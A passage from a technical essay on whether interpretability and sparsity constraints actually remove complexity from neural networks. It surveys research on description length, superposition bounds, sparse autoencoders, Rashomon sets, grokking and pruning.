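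Better predictions may still offset the extra bits. Over a billion tokens, the sparse model offsets 8.1 million bits of mask if it predicts each token 0.0081 bits better on average. But a constraint that removes 99 per cent of a network's weights has not necessarily removed any complexity, because some of the information may have moved from the values of the weights into their positions.

### Training for a short description

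*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses description length as the training objective for small networks and compares it with the usual L1 and L2 penalties. Engineers add one of these penalties to the training loss to discourage overfitting. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

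Abudy and colleagues argue that neither the L1 nor the L2 penalty limits how much a network can store. Both prefer a weight of 0.02234 to one of 0.1 because it is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits to write than 1/10. In principle, a network could store its whole training text as the binary digits after the point in a single weight. That weight would be smaller than 1, so L1 and L2 would barely penalize it, and it would add only one to a count of nonzero weights. The researchers call this smuggling. Their measure of |*H*| writes each weight as a fraction and counts the bits of the numerator and denominator, so smuggled text adds its full length to the total. The measure also counts the network's units, their types and their connections.

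In each of the six tasks, a network has to predict the next symbol in a made-up language. Three of the languages require counting: a run of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, the same followed by equally many *c*s, and Dyck-1, which consists of properly matched parentheses. Dyck-2 mixes parentheses with square brackets, so the network has to remember which kind was opened last. The last two are nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a tiny fragment of English about dogs that chase dogs.

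Because the researchers wrote the grammars, they knew the correct probabilities for every next symbol. For each task they had a "golden" network, a small recurrent network that produces exactly those probabilities. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The researchers then searched for better networks with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score well. The starting population included the golden network, so with a sound objective, the search should keep it or replace it with something at least as good.

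The table gives the lengths of the golden network and the network that the description-length objective selected. It then shows how far each objective's chosen network was from the best possible loss on a test set of all strings up to some length.

| Task | Golden network, bits | Selected by description length, bits | Test gap, description length | Test gap, L1 | Test gap, L2 | Test gap, no penalty |
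|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*s then *b*s | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| *a*s, *b*s, *c*s | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The toy English results show the trade-off in bits. With no penalty, the search produced a network of 2,625 bits that encoded the training data in 2,142 bits. Under the description-length objective it chose a network of 414 bits that needed 2,232. The larger network had saved 90 bits on the data and spent about 2,200 extra bits on itself, and on new sentences it was much worse. (Even with no penalty, the researchers capped networks at three times the golden network's length, to stop them growing without limit.)

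The nested sums come closest to a real removal of complexity. The selected network is less than half as long as the golden one, and its test loss is no worse. But the researchers built that golden network by hand, so the result shows that a hand-built network can be longer than necessary, which is a weaker finding than shortening an ordinary trained network would be. For Dyck-2 and toy English, the shorter networks fit the test data slightly worse, so part of the reduction in length came from giving up performance. The toy English network also gave probability zero to some symbols that occurred in the test strings. Its loss would have been infinite if the researchers had not replaced the zeros with a tiny number, as they did for most of the networks trained with the other objectives.

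The experiment mainly shows that the objective keeps good solutions, since the search began with one. Abudy and colleagues had found the golden network for Dyck-1 in an earlier search under the same objective, so its survival is unsurprising. They list a single random seed. The objective also has no usable gradient, because the length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes smoothly. This rules out gradient descent, which trains practically all modern networks. Each genetic search ran for up to two days on 252 processor cores, for networks a few hundred bits long.

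The researchers used ordinary gradient training with L1, L2 and no penalty on the three tasks where it was possible, starting from golden weights. In each case the network drifted away from those weights. On Dyck-1 the test gap rose from 0.8 per cent to 1.0 with no penalty, 5.0 with L1 and 4.4 with L2, and the description of the weights grew from 148 bits to around 5,000. The growth in bits is partly due to how the weights are encoded. If training nudges a weight from 1/2 to 0.50013, the network behaves almost identically, but the fraction takes many more digits to write. The encoding does not explain the rise in test loss, although the researchers tried only one strength for each penalty.

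### When small weights do mean short programs

L2 penalties do badly in that comparison, and yet a 2026 preprint proves that networks with the smallest possible weights are, in a sense, the shortest programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, wanted to explain why networks generalise better when training keeps their weights small, usually through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The theorem covers networks whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function *f*, take the smallest value that the sum of the weights' *p*-th powers can have in any network that computes *f* (with *p* = 2 this is the L2 penalty), and divide it by δ*ᵖ*. The result approaches

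*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

as *K*(*f*) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

With a fixed step, the smallest nonzero weight is δ, so keeping the sum low amounts to having few nonzero weights. The proof relates the number of nonzero weights to program length in both directions. A network with *k* nonzero weights needs at most about *k* neurons, since the rest have no inputs, so a program can describe it by listing each weight with an address of about log₂ *k* bits. This description can't be shorter than the shortest program, which limits how few nonzero weights the network can have.

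In the other direction, Musat stores the shortest program in the mask of a large matrix, encoding the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero weights. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and the rest of the network runs the program. The logarithm in the formula comes entirely from the mask, because each weight's value can hold only a fixed number of bits, while its position holds more as the matrix grows. Fixed precision prevents anyone from hiding a corpus in one weight, but the positions of many weights can still store it.

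The theorem comes with strict conditions:

- The network has to loop, applying the same layers again and again with a memory that can grow, so that it can run any program. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed context does not qualify.
- The weights have fixed precision.
- The network has to compute the function exactly, on every input.
- The result is about the limit of very complex functions.
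- It is about the best possible network, and Musat says that it does not cover the training process.

Musat's construction also gets close to the limit only for very large programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, while the sizes prescribed by the construction give about 376,000. At a terabyte, the construction still uses about twice as many weights as the formula gives. A better construction might approach the limit at smaller sizes. Musat used language models extensively to construct the proofs and reports checking what they proposed.

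Abudy and colleagues' results only appear to conflict with Musat's. The weights in Abudy and colleagues' networks could be arbitrarily fine fractions, so a weight could always shrink further if it was written as a longer fraction. On the first counting task, the L2 search cut the sum of squared weights from 15 to about 3 while the description grew from 139 bits to 600. In Musat's networks, a weight that shrinks below δ has to become zero, which shortens the description. Real networks also have fixed precision, but usually 16 or 32 bits of it, which leaves a lot of room for descriptions to grow as weights shrink, as they did in Abudy and colleagues' experiments.

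Musat's theorem is the best theoretical support for the idea that ordinary training ends near the shortest possible solution. Weight decay is standard, and if training with it reached the best possible network and the theorem's other conditions held, that network would be close to the shortest program. The argument therefore depends on whether training gets anywhere near the best possible network.

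Shaw and colleagues found a case where training missed a much shorter solution. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They built a transformer by compiling a short program into its weights, and measured its description at about 870 bits under a code for which they had proved the long-run guarantees above. They then trained the same kind of transformer from random weights, with description length as part of the objective. The trained network got every training example right, but its description was 2.8 million bits, more than 3,000 times as long. On strings longer than those in training, the compiled network was always right, while the trained one was right 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

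Nobody reported a bit count for the transformer trained in the ordinary way, but its training did not reward a short description, and it did slightly worse on long strings, at 56.4 per cent. The short solution scored far better on the objective than anything training produced, so the problem was that the search failed to find it. In a smaller follow-up with a two-layer network, the researchers traced part of the problem to the code they were training alongside the weights. The good solution needs weights clustered tightly around a few separate values, and training from a random start merged the clusters into one broad hump.

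The factor of 3,000 is probably due in large part to the choice of task. Parity has a solution that fits in a line of code, while a transformer has millions of bits available to solve it. Predicting English presumably has no solution nearly that short, so the excess could be a much smaller share of a language model's description length.

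## Short, fast and readable are different kinds of simplicity

A network with a short description can still be slow to run or hard to follow. When people ask whether a constraint removes complexity, they may mean any of four quantities: the length of the network's description in bits, the number of operations needed to run it, the number of parts a reader has to inspect, or the effort needed to understand those parts.

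Three ways of checking whether a ten-digit number is prime differ in how short, fast and readable they are. Trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root, takes a few lines of code, and almost anyone can see why it works, but it can need nearly 100,000 divisions. Searches like this often combine a short program with a long running time. A program can instead look the number up in a sorted table of all ten-digit primes in about 29 comparisons. Every entry is easy to read, but there are some 404 million of them. The Miller–Rabin test takes a few lines of code and a few hundred multiplications, so it is short and fast, but you need some number theory to see why the answer is right.

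Replacing trial division with the table removes nearly all the operations but adds 404 million entries.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish several measures of how simple an explanation of a neural network is: the number of things it refers to, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They note that such measures can rank explanations differently. They are most wary of counting things, because it is often unclear what counts as one thing, and a very complicated object adds as much to the count as a very simple one. A circuit of 12 neurons is small by this count even if each neuron combines thousands of inputs.

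### Parity as a list of rules

The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained did not learn a very short solution to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

Suppose the solution must be a readable list of rules. Each rule joins conditions with AND, and the answer is yes if any rule applies, so the list is an OR of ANDs. For two bits, the list is easy to read: "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0" or "the first bit is 0 and the second is 1".

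In a list of rules that identifies 20-bit strings with an odd number of 1s, every rule has to mention all 20 bits. If a rule left out bit 7, it would still apply after that bit flipped, but the flip changes the parity, so the rule would be wrong for one of the two strings. Each rule therefore covers exactly one string. *Introduction to Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, concludes that the list needs a separate rule for every string with an odd number of 1s. That is half of the 2²⁰ strings, or 524,288 rules.

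A chain of XOR gates does the same job with 19. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One gate combines the first two bits, the next combines that result with the third bit, and so on to the end. (XOR is a richer building block than AND or OR, but building each XOR from three AND and OR gates brings the total only to 57.)

A compromise is to split the 20 bits into five groups of four, write 8 rules for the parity of each group, and combine the five results with 16 more rules, for a total of 56.

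| Form | Rules or gates in total | Stages that must run in sequence | Most rules or gates active on any one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of XOR gates | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Five groups of four | 56 | 4 | 6 |
| Single list of rules | 524,288 | 2 | 1 |

The first column ranks the three forms in the opposite order from the other two columns. The single list is the largest, but if all the rules can run at the same time, it finishes in two stages, an AND and an OR. Only one of its rules is active on any input, so one line explains any single answer. Arranging the XOR gates as a tree instead of a chain would cut their stages to five. The three forms take nearly the same number of bits to describe, because a few lines of code can print any of them, including all 524,288 rules.

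Human effort is harder to quantify. Each rule is clear, but reading them all at one per second would take six days without a break, and the reader might still not notice that they describe parity. The XOR chain takes a minute if the reader knows what XOR does.

So a constraint that looks readable can force a solution that is far more complex than necessary on most measures, instead of only moving complexity elsewhere. Parity is an extreme case, since flipping any bit changes the answer. Deciding whether all 20 bits are 1 takes a single rule, so a list of rules is the better choice there. Allowing more layers of AND and OR helps with parity, as the compromise shows, but for any fixed number of layers, the number of gates still grows faster than any polynomial as the strings get longer.

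### The cost of giving every feature its own neuron

Many interpretability constraints are meant to prevent superposition, so that each neuron has one meaning. The number of extra neurons this requires depends on how many features an ordinary network computes with its mixed neurons. *Interpretability isn't Free* raised the possibility that the number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so that a layer of twenty neurons might need a million to give each feature its own. Later theory puts the limit much lower.

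*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that receives *m* features, each on or off, and has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair its own neuron takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

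In their more compact design, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. A later layer detects whether features A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other features may also make some of these neurons fire, but this is rare when only a few features are on at once, and averaging reduces the effect. Even when the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows only like *m*^(2/3) in their headline result and like √*m* in one of their theorems, ignoring powers of log *m*.

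Those logarithms can make the network larger than one with a neuron for every pair. For inputs that are not in superposition, the proof sketch uses a width on the order of (log *m*)⁸, divided by the square of the permitted error. If we set the unknown constant to 1 and ignore the error term, 1,000 features need about 5 million neurons, ten times as many as one neuron per pair, and the two designs are equally wide at around 10,000 features. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and cover only on-off features.

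In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit instead used a counting argument to find a lower limit on the number of neurons needed. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed function, so the weights need to store little information. But suppose one architecture has to be able to compute any list of ANDs, depending on its weights. Take 1,000 features and a list of 1,000 ANDs. Each AND is one of 499,500 pairs, so specifying it takes about 18.9 bits, and the whole list takes about 18,900. The weights have to hold these bits, because nothing else in the network depends on the list. At 8 bits per weight, that requires at least 2,366 weights, and the smallest square layer with that many is 49 neurons wide.

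This is a provable lower bound, which the shortest-program argument couldn't provide. It holds for typical lists, but a list that follows a simple rule can have a much shorter description. In general, Adler and Shavit show that computing *m*′ features takes at least on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ parameters and √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons. These bounds do not depend on the activation function, and they still hold if the network makes some mistakes.

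It is worth comparing the 49-neuron layer with an unmixed one that does the same job:

| | One neuron per AND | Mixed layer at the counting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 49 |
| Nonzero weights | 2,000 | 2,401 |
| Description length | about 18,900 bits | about 19,200 bits |
| Multiplications, if the hardware multiplies full matrices | 1,000,000 | 2,401 |

The unmixed layer has about twenty times as many neurons but takes no more bits to describe, because it is the list of pairs written out as a network. Superposition has saved neurons and, on ordinary hardware, multiplications, but no bits. Nobody has shown that a 49-neuron layer can do this. Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of √*m*′ · log *m*′ neurons, which is close to their limit for large lists. It also assumes that very few features are on at once. For *v* active features, the number of neurons rises by a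 factor of about *v* · 2^*v* · log *m*, and with ten active features, *v* · 2^*v* is already 10,240.

The same counting limits how much an unmixed network can grow. With as many input features as output features and 8-bit weights, a square layer of twenty neurons can compute at most about 220 arbitrarily chosen ANDs. A layer of 1,000 neurons can compute at most about 230,000, so its unmixed version might have to be about 230 times as wide. Adler and Shavit's general limit is on the order of *n*²/log *n* features for *n* neurons. A layer can store exponentially many features, as the 2022 post supposed, but computing with them takes weights, and the layer has only about *n*² weights.

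No one knows how close an ordinary trained network comes to these limits. Adler and Shavit cite work that extracted about twelve million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

The minimum width of a layer also depends on how errors are measured. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how many numbers a layer must contain so that later units can read every pairwise AND from it correctly. They assume *m* features, of which a random *k* are on, with *k* very small compared with *m*. If each readout uses a cutoff halfway between one active feature and two, the layer needs 8*k* log *m* numbers for every output to be correct with high probability, and 16*k* log *m* to bring the average number of errors to zero. With the best cutoff, these fall to 2*k* log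 *m* and 4*k* log *m* respectively. The second criterion requires more because a rare input can produce many errors at once, which raises the average but hardly affects the probability that every output is correct.

For 10,000 features with 10 on at a time, their formulas give a layer of roughly 1,150 to 1,840 numbers, although the formulas are exact only in the limit. That is the size needed to store the features in a usable form, and it leaves out the readout units, one for each of the 50 million pairs of features.

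### Making the explanation simpler

Researchers can also leave a network unchanged and look for a simpler account of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders with few active features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue in *Interpretability as Compression* that autoencoders should instead minimise the number of bits needed to describe the activations.

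If *L*₀ features are active out of a dictionary of *D*, and each active value takes *B* bits, then describing the activations for one token takes at most about

*L*₀ · (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

The logarithm counts the bits needed to state which features are active, as the mask does for a sparse network. For an autoencoder trained on the small language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. If the dictionary instead contained one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would ever be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of this description at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. The larger figure comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them. Even with the correction, the sparsest description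 is longer than the one with 65 active features, as they argue.

The calculation leaves out the dictionary, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the autoencoder recovers only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 entries takes about 154 million bits, which the savings would offset after about 39,000 tokens. Nobody could write down a dictionary with an entry for every text.

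Ayonrinde and colleagues also show how counting active features can mislead. Suppose features A and B each occur a tenth of the time, independently. An autoencoder can have one entry for each, or it can have three entries: A alone, B alone and both together. The three-entry version has fewer active features on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20. But its description takes about 0.954 bits instead of 0.938, because the extra entry is rarely useful. If A and B always occurred together, a single combined entry would halve the description. Counting bits therefore favours a combined feature only when the combination is common enough.

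In an experiment with handwritten digits, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error learned different kinds of features. Those with the fewest active features learned something close to whole digits, and those with many learned tiny fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description learned pen strokes that appear in several digits. This result is encouraging, but the experiment used only one small dataset of images.

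Besides a short description, they want each feature to be understandable separately, so that an explanation of several features is just the sum of their individual explanations. 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. This requirement belongs to the fourth measure, human effort, and the bit count does not capture it.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of a good explanation. It describes a model as a set of parts wired together and divides the length of an explanation in two. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe the parts and the wiring, and interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Rewriting a model in a simpler form that computes the same thing improves the explanation only if it reduces representation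 complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. Replacing the 524,288 parity rules with XOR gates would easily pass this test, since the reader only has to learn XOR. A shorter version of a model might fail it if the new features are harder to relate to familiar concepts.

Only representation complexity can be measured objectively, because interpretation complexity depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to forms that people are likely to find readable, such as sparse ones. Shortening the description then helps the reader, if the guess about readability is correct. They add that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity, which people don't have. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves finding such rewritings automatically to future work.

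In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to explain a network through its weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, and train the split so that as few pieces as possible matter on any given input. In a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, they found many pieces with recognisable roles.

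Someone could use few pieces per input without explaining how the model works, by inventing a separate piece for every training example that gives the right output on that example alone. The result would be a giant lookup table that uses only one piece at a time. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to be preserved when they ablate any combination of the supposedly irrelevant pieces, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

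Their method passes this test only in part. The model's predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and by 40.2 after 320 steps, so some sets of "irrelevant" pieces drastically change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit faint interference that never matters in practice, but they suspect a better method could get much closer.

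They also point out a limit that better engineering wouldn't fix. Their method shortens the list of weights that matter on an input, but researchers want a short account of the computation those weights perform. Shortening the list, they write, is "merely a proxy measure". Two lists can each have ten pieces, but the pieces in one might add up while those in the other change one another's effects wherever they meet at a neuron. The second computation would be much harder to follow. An early check suggested that the interactions in their model are simpler than the worst case, but they call this far from definitive. They know of no general measure of how simple a piece is as a computation, and regard finding one as an open problem.

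An explanation can become simpler by describing a different computation from the one the model performs. A cross-layer transcoder is an added network of sparse features that researchers train to imitate a model's layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to any later one, so it can skip the steps in between. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the result of a one-week research sprint, tested this on a toy model whose logical steps the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a deep circuit, in which each step uses the result of the previous one, with a sum of shallow circuits that go straight from input to output. The explanation matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it.

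For example, suppose a model computes the parity of three bits by finding the parity of the first two in an early layer and combining the result with the third bit later. A transcoder can skip the intermediate result by using four features, one for each of the strings 100, 010, 001 and 111. At most one of these is active on any input, whereas a faithful account can need two active features, one for each step. A penalty on active features therefore favours the false account, and the researchers found that widely used sparsity penalties can push transcoders towards it. The four-feature version wrongly implies that switching off the model's intermediate result would not change the output.

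In this case the model still performs the same operations, and only the explanation has become simpler. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary. The researchers found that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one account must therefore be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

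Constraining a network during training changes the network that runs, so the resulting simplicity can be real. However, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits pruned from such networks can misrepresent what the full model does.

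## Why a constraint might find a simpler solution

A constraint can remove complexity only if a simpler solution exists that performs equally well, and only if training under the constraint reaches it. Written out, the case for removal has four premises:

1. Many different solutions reach the same loss.
2. Some of these solutions are much simpler than others.
3. Ordinary training does not pick the simplest.
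4. A constraint can steer training to a simpler one without raising the loss.

The argument that complexity is conserved assumes that ordinary training already ends near the minimum complexity, which conflicts with premise 3. The evidence that equally good models differ in complexity comes mostly from statistical work on small tabular datasets. The evidence about which of these models training produces, and whether anyone can influence that, comes mostly from tiny neural networks.

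### Sets of equally good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Choose a family of models, such as all decision trees up to some depth, and a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in the family for which

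loss(*f*) ≤ loss(best model) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the family that belongs to this set.

The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Suppose a family has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the family. With 526 simple models, the chance that all of them are bad is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the family is good, it takes 5,156 simple models to bring that chance equally low.

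The researchers acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so another of their theorems uses two different conditions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model with nearly the same outputs. The second is that the loss changes smoothly, so that models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same loss. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain several simple models. But for language models, the first condition nearly assumes the answer, because people disagree about whether a good large network has a much simpler counterpart that behaves almost identically.

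Semenova and her co-authors also ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public datasets, most of which had 15 to 25 columns. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, and counted a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the best. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five algorithms performed within about five points of one another, so the simple ones did about as well as the complex ones. The algorithms sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small too, so similar performance does not show that the ratio is large.

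Even a ratio that counted as large in this experiment was about 10⁻³⁷ per cent. Good trees may be numerous, but nobody would find one by drawing trees at random. Five points is also a generous tolerance for calling two models equally good, although the results did not seem to depend much on that choice.

### Noise, and the step from tables to language

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that large Rashomon sets are common because of randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that no dataset records, such as whether the person finds a job. Reported estimates of the share of noisy labels in real datasets range from 8 to 38.5 per cent.

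The effect is easy to work out if noise flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ. A model that is wrong on a fraction *e* of the true labels will be wrong on a fraction

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*

of the noisy ones. If ρ is 0.2, a model with 5 per cent errors appears to have 23 per cent, and a model with 7 per cent appears to have 24.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best.

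Noise also makes each model's score less certain. The variance of a right-or-wrong score with error rate *q* is *q*(1 − *q*). For the better model, this rises from 0.0475 to 0.177, so on 1,000 test examples the standard error of its measured error rate grows from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

Semenova and her co-authors (2023) explain that higher variance makes complex models overfit, so they do worse on data they have not seen. Analysts notice and switch to a simpler family, such as shallower trees, and a larger fraction of the models in that family perform well. The researchers proved this last step for decision trees under some assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that noise can put models of widely differing complexity into the same Rashomon set, which matters for premise 2.

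In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes her team's attempt to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and electrical records, some going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods they tried beat logistic regression. She thinks that for most noisy problems with tabular data, very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones. She does not extend this to vision and language, where enormous neural networks dominate. She calls these problems non-noisy, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

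Language does not fit this division neatly. Predicting the next token is noisy by her definition, since many words can follow "She opened the". But the argument that noise leads to simple models depends on overfitting, and the penalty for variance shrinks as the number of examples grows. A language model trains on so many tokens that much of the randomness averages out, and larger models keep predicting better. The results on tabular data show that simple and complex models can perform equally well, but they are weak evidence that the same is true on tasks where larger models keep doing better.

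The tools for checking are also recent. According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), earlier methods for computing Rashomon sets all dealt with yes-or-no questions about tabular data. That paper offers the first method for images.

Researchers have direct evidence that neural networks can reach the same performance in different ways. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which small networks trained on modular addition learned qualitatively different algorithms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that even a perfect explanation of an ordinary network describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and proposes narrowing the set during training. Different algorithms can be equally complex, though, so this evidence supports premise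 1 better than premise 2.

### Memorising first, simplifying later

Modular arithmetic is also a case where training moves a network from a complex solution to a simple one. On a clock face, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Researchers show a network some of these sums with their answers and test it on the rest. The network can store the answers it has seen or learn the rule. A clock with 97 hours has 9,409 possible sums, and storing the answers to half of them takes about 31,000 bits, while the rule fits in a line of code.

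In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of this kind. After a few hundred training steps, the network got all the training sums right but did very badly on unseen ones. With a small amount of weight decay, it learned to answer the unseen sums too, but only after about 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it never learned to. Power and colleagues, who first reported this late switch, called it grokking.

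To find out whether the network had become simpler, DeMoss and colleagues made its weights as coarse as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with gzip and recorded the file size. They couldn't use the number of weights, which is fixed during training, and the size of the weights would have been misleading, since a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1. The coarsening removes random digits left over from the start of training. Without it, the files were more than ten times larger and their size barely changed during training.

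With the coarsening, the measured complexity rose while the network memorised and fell when it began to generalise. In the networks trained without weight decay, it rose and stayed high. File size gives only an upper limit on the true complexity, but here only the networks with smaller files had found the rule.

Fitting the training data was therefore not enough to select the simple solution, but adding a mild pressure on the weights was. Weight decay is already a standard part of training, so grokking could support the view that ordinary training ends near the floor. However, the simplification took hundreds of times as many steps as the memorising did, and an ordinary training run may well stop before it happens. Modular arithmetic also has an extremely short rule, so the result doesn't show how much of a large language model consists of memorised cases that a rule could replace.

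### Wider networks keep more weights

If training found the smallest solution, making a network wider should not change how many weights it needs, because a wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*.

In one of their experiments, fully connected networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The default network had layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and the others were between a tenth and five times as wide. The researchers stopped training each one at the same loss, 0.2. They then deleted the smallest 2 per cent of the weights in each layer, and repeated this until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. They did not retrain between deletions, because retraining could have produced a different solution from the one they wanted to measure.

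| Width | Weights before pruning | Share still needed | Weights still needed (approx.) | Share expected if the needed number never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 | 6.0% |

The widest network needed about 37 times as many weights as the narrowest to reach the same loss on the same task. Even after pruning, it had more weights than any of the narrower networks had before pruning. Convolutional and residual networks trained on small colour photographs also needed many more weights when they were wider. The residual networks needed between 53 and 55 per cent of their weights at every width.

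This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, at least when complexity means the number of weights. Shaw and colleagues' transformers are another example, since they missed a very short solution to parity. But Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, the pressure that made the difference in grokking. Deleting the smallest weights is also a crude way to find how many weights a network needs. A small weight can be crucial, so the network may need fewer than this method suggests. A network with more weights also doesn't necessarily have a longer description length, because a wide network might spread one computation over many weights that could all be stored at low precision.

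One possible reason the researchers considered for why wider networks keep more was that weights that start small stay small, which would fix the prunable share before training. This was wrong in the fully connected networks. By chance, 16 per cent of the connections would be among the smallest 40 per cent both before and after training, but in the first layer of the widest network only 3.1 per cent were. In the convolutional networks the overlap was far above chance, so the starting weights may matter there.

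Another possibility is that the functions of a wide network are more separate, with fewer meanings per neuron. The extra weights would then make the network easier to interpret, so a smaller network would not necessarily be more interpretable. The evidence for this is thin. An earlier study by Park found more selective neurons in wider layers for two training methods, but mixed results for plain gradient descent, the method used for the numbers in the table.

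### One feature per neuron at the same loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to steer training towards readable solutions. They generated data with 512 features, each present one time in 64, and used a fixed random projection to compress them into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with one layer of 1,024 neurons to recover the original features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic, or having a single meaning, if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response when they switched on the features one at a time.

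The researchers first varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The networks all reached the same loss but had very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one such neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, and the researchers could not work out what those networks were doing. They suspected that the solutions lie in separate basins, meaning that training could not move from one to another without the loss first rising.

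The single-meaning neurons all had a clearly negative bias, which is the constant a neuron adds to its weighted sum before the ReLU. A negative bias works as a threshold that keeps the neuron silent when other features cause only weak interference. So the researchers started every bias at about −1. At that value no neuron fires on any input, so changing a weight slightly has no effect on the loss, and training cannot begin. To fix this, they shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched the shrinking off for the second half of training.

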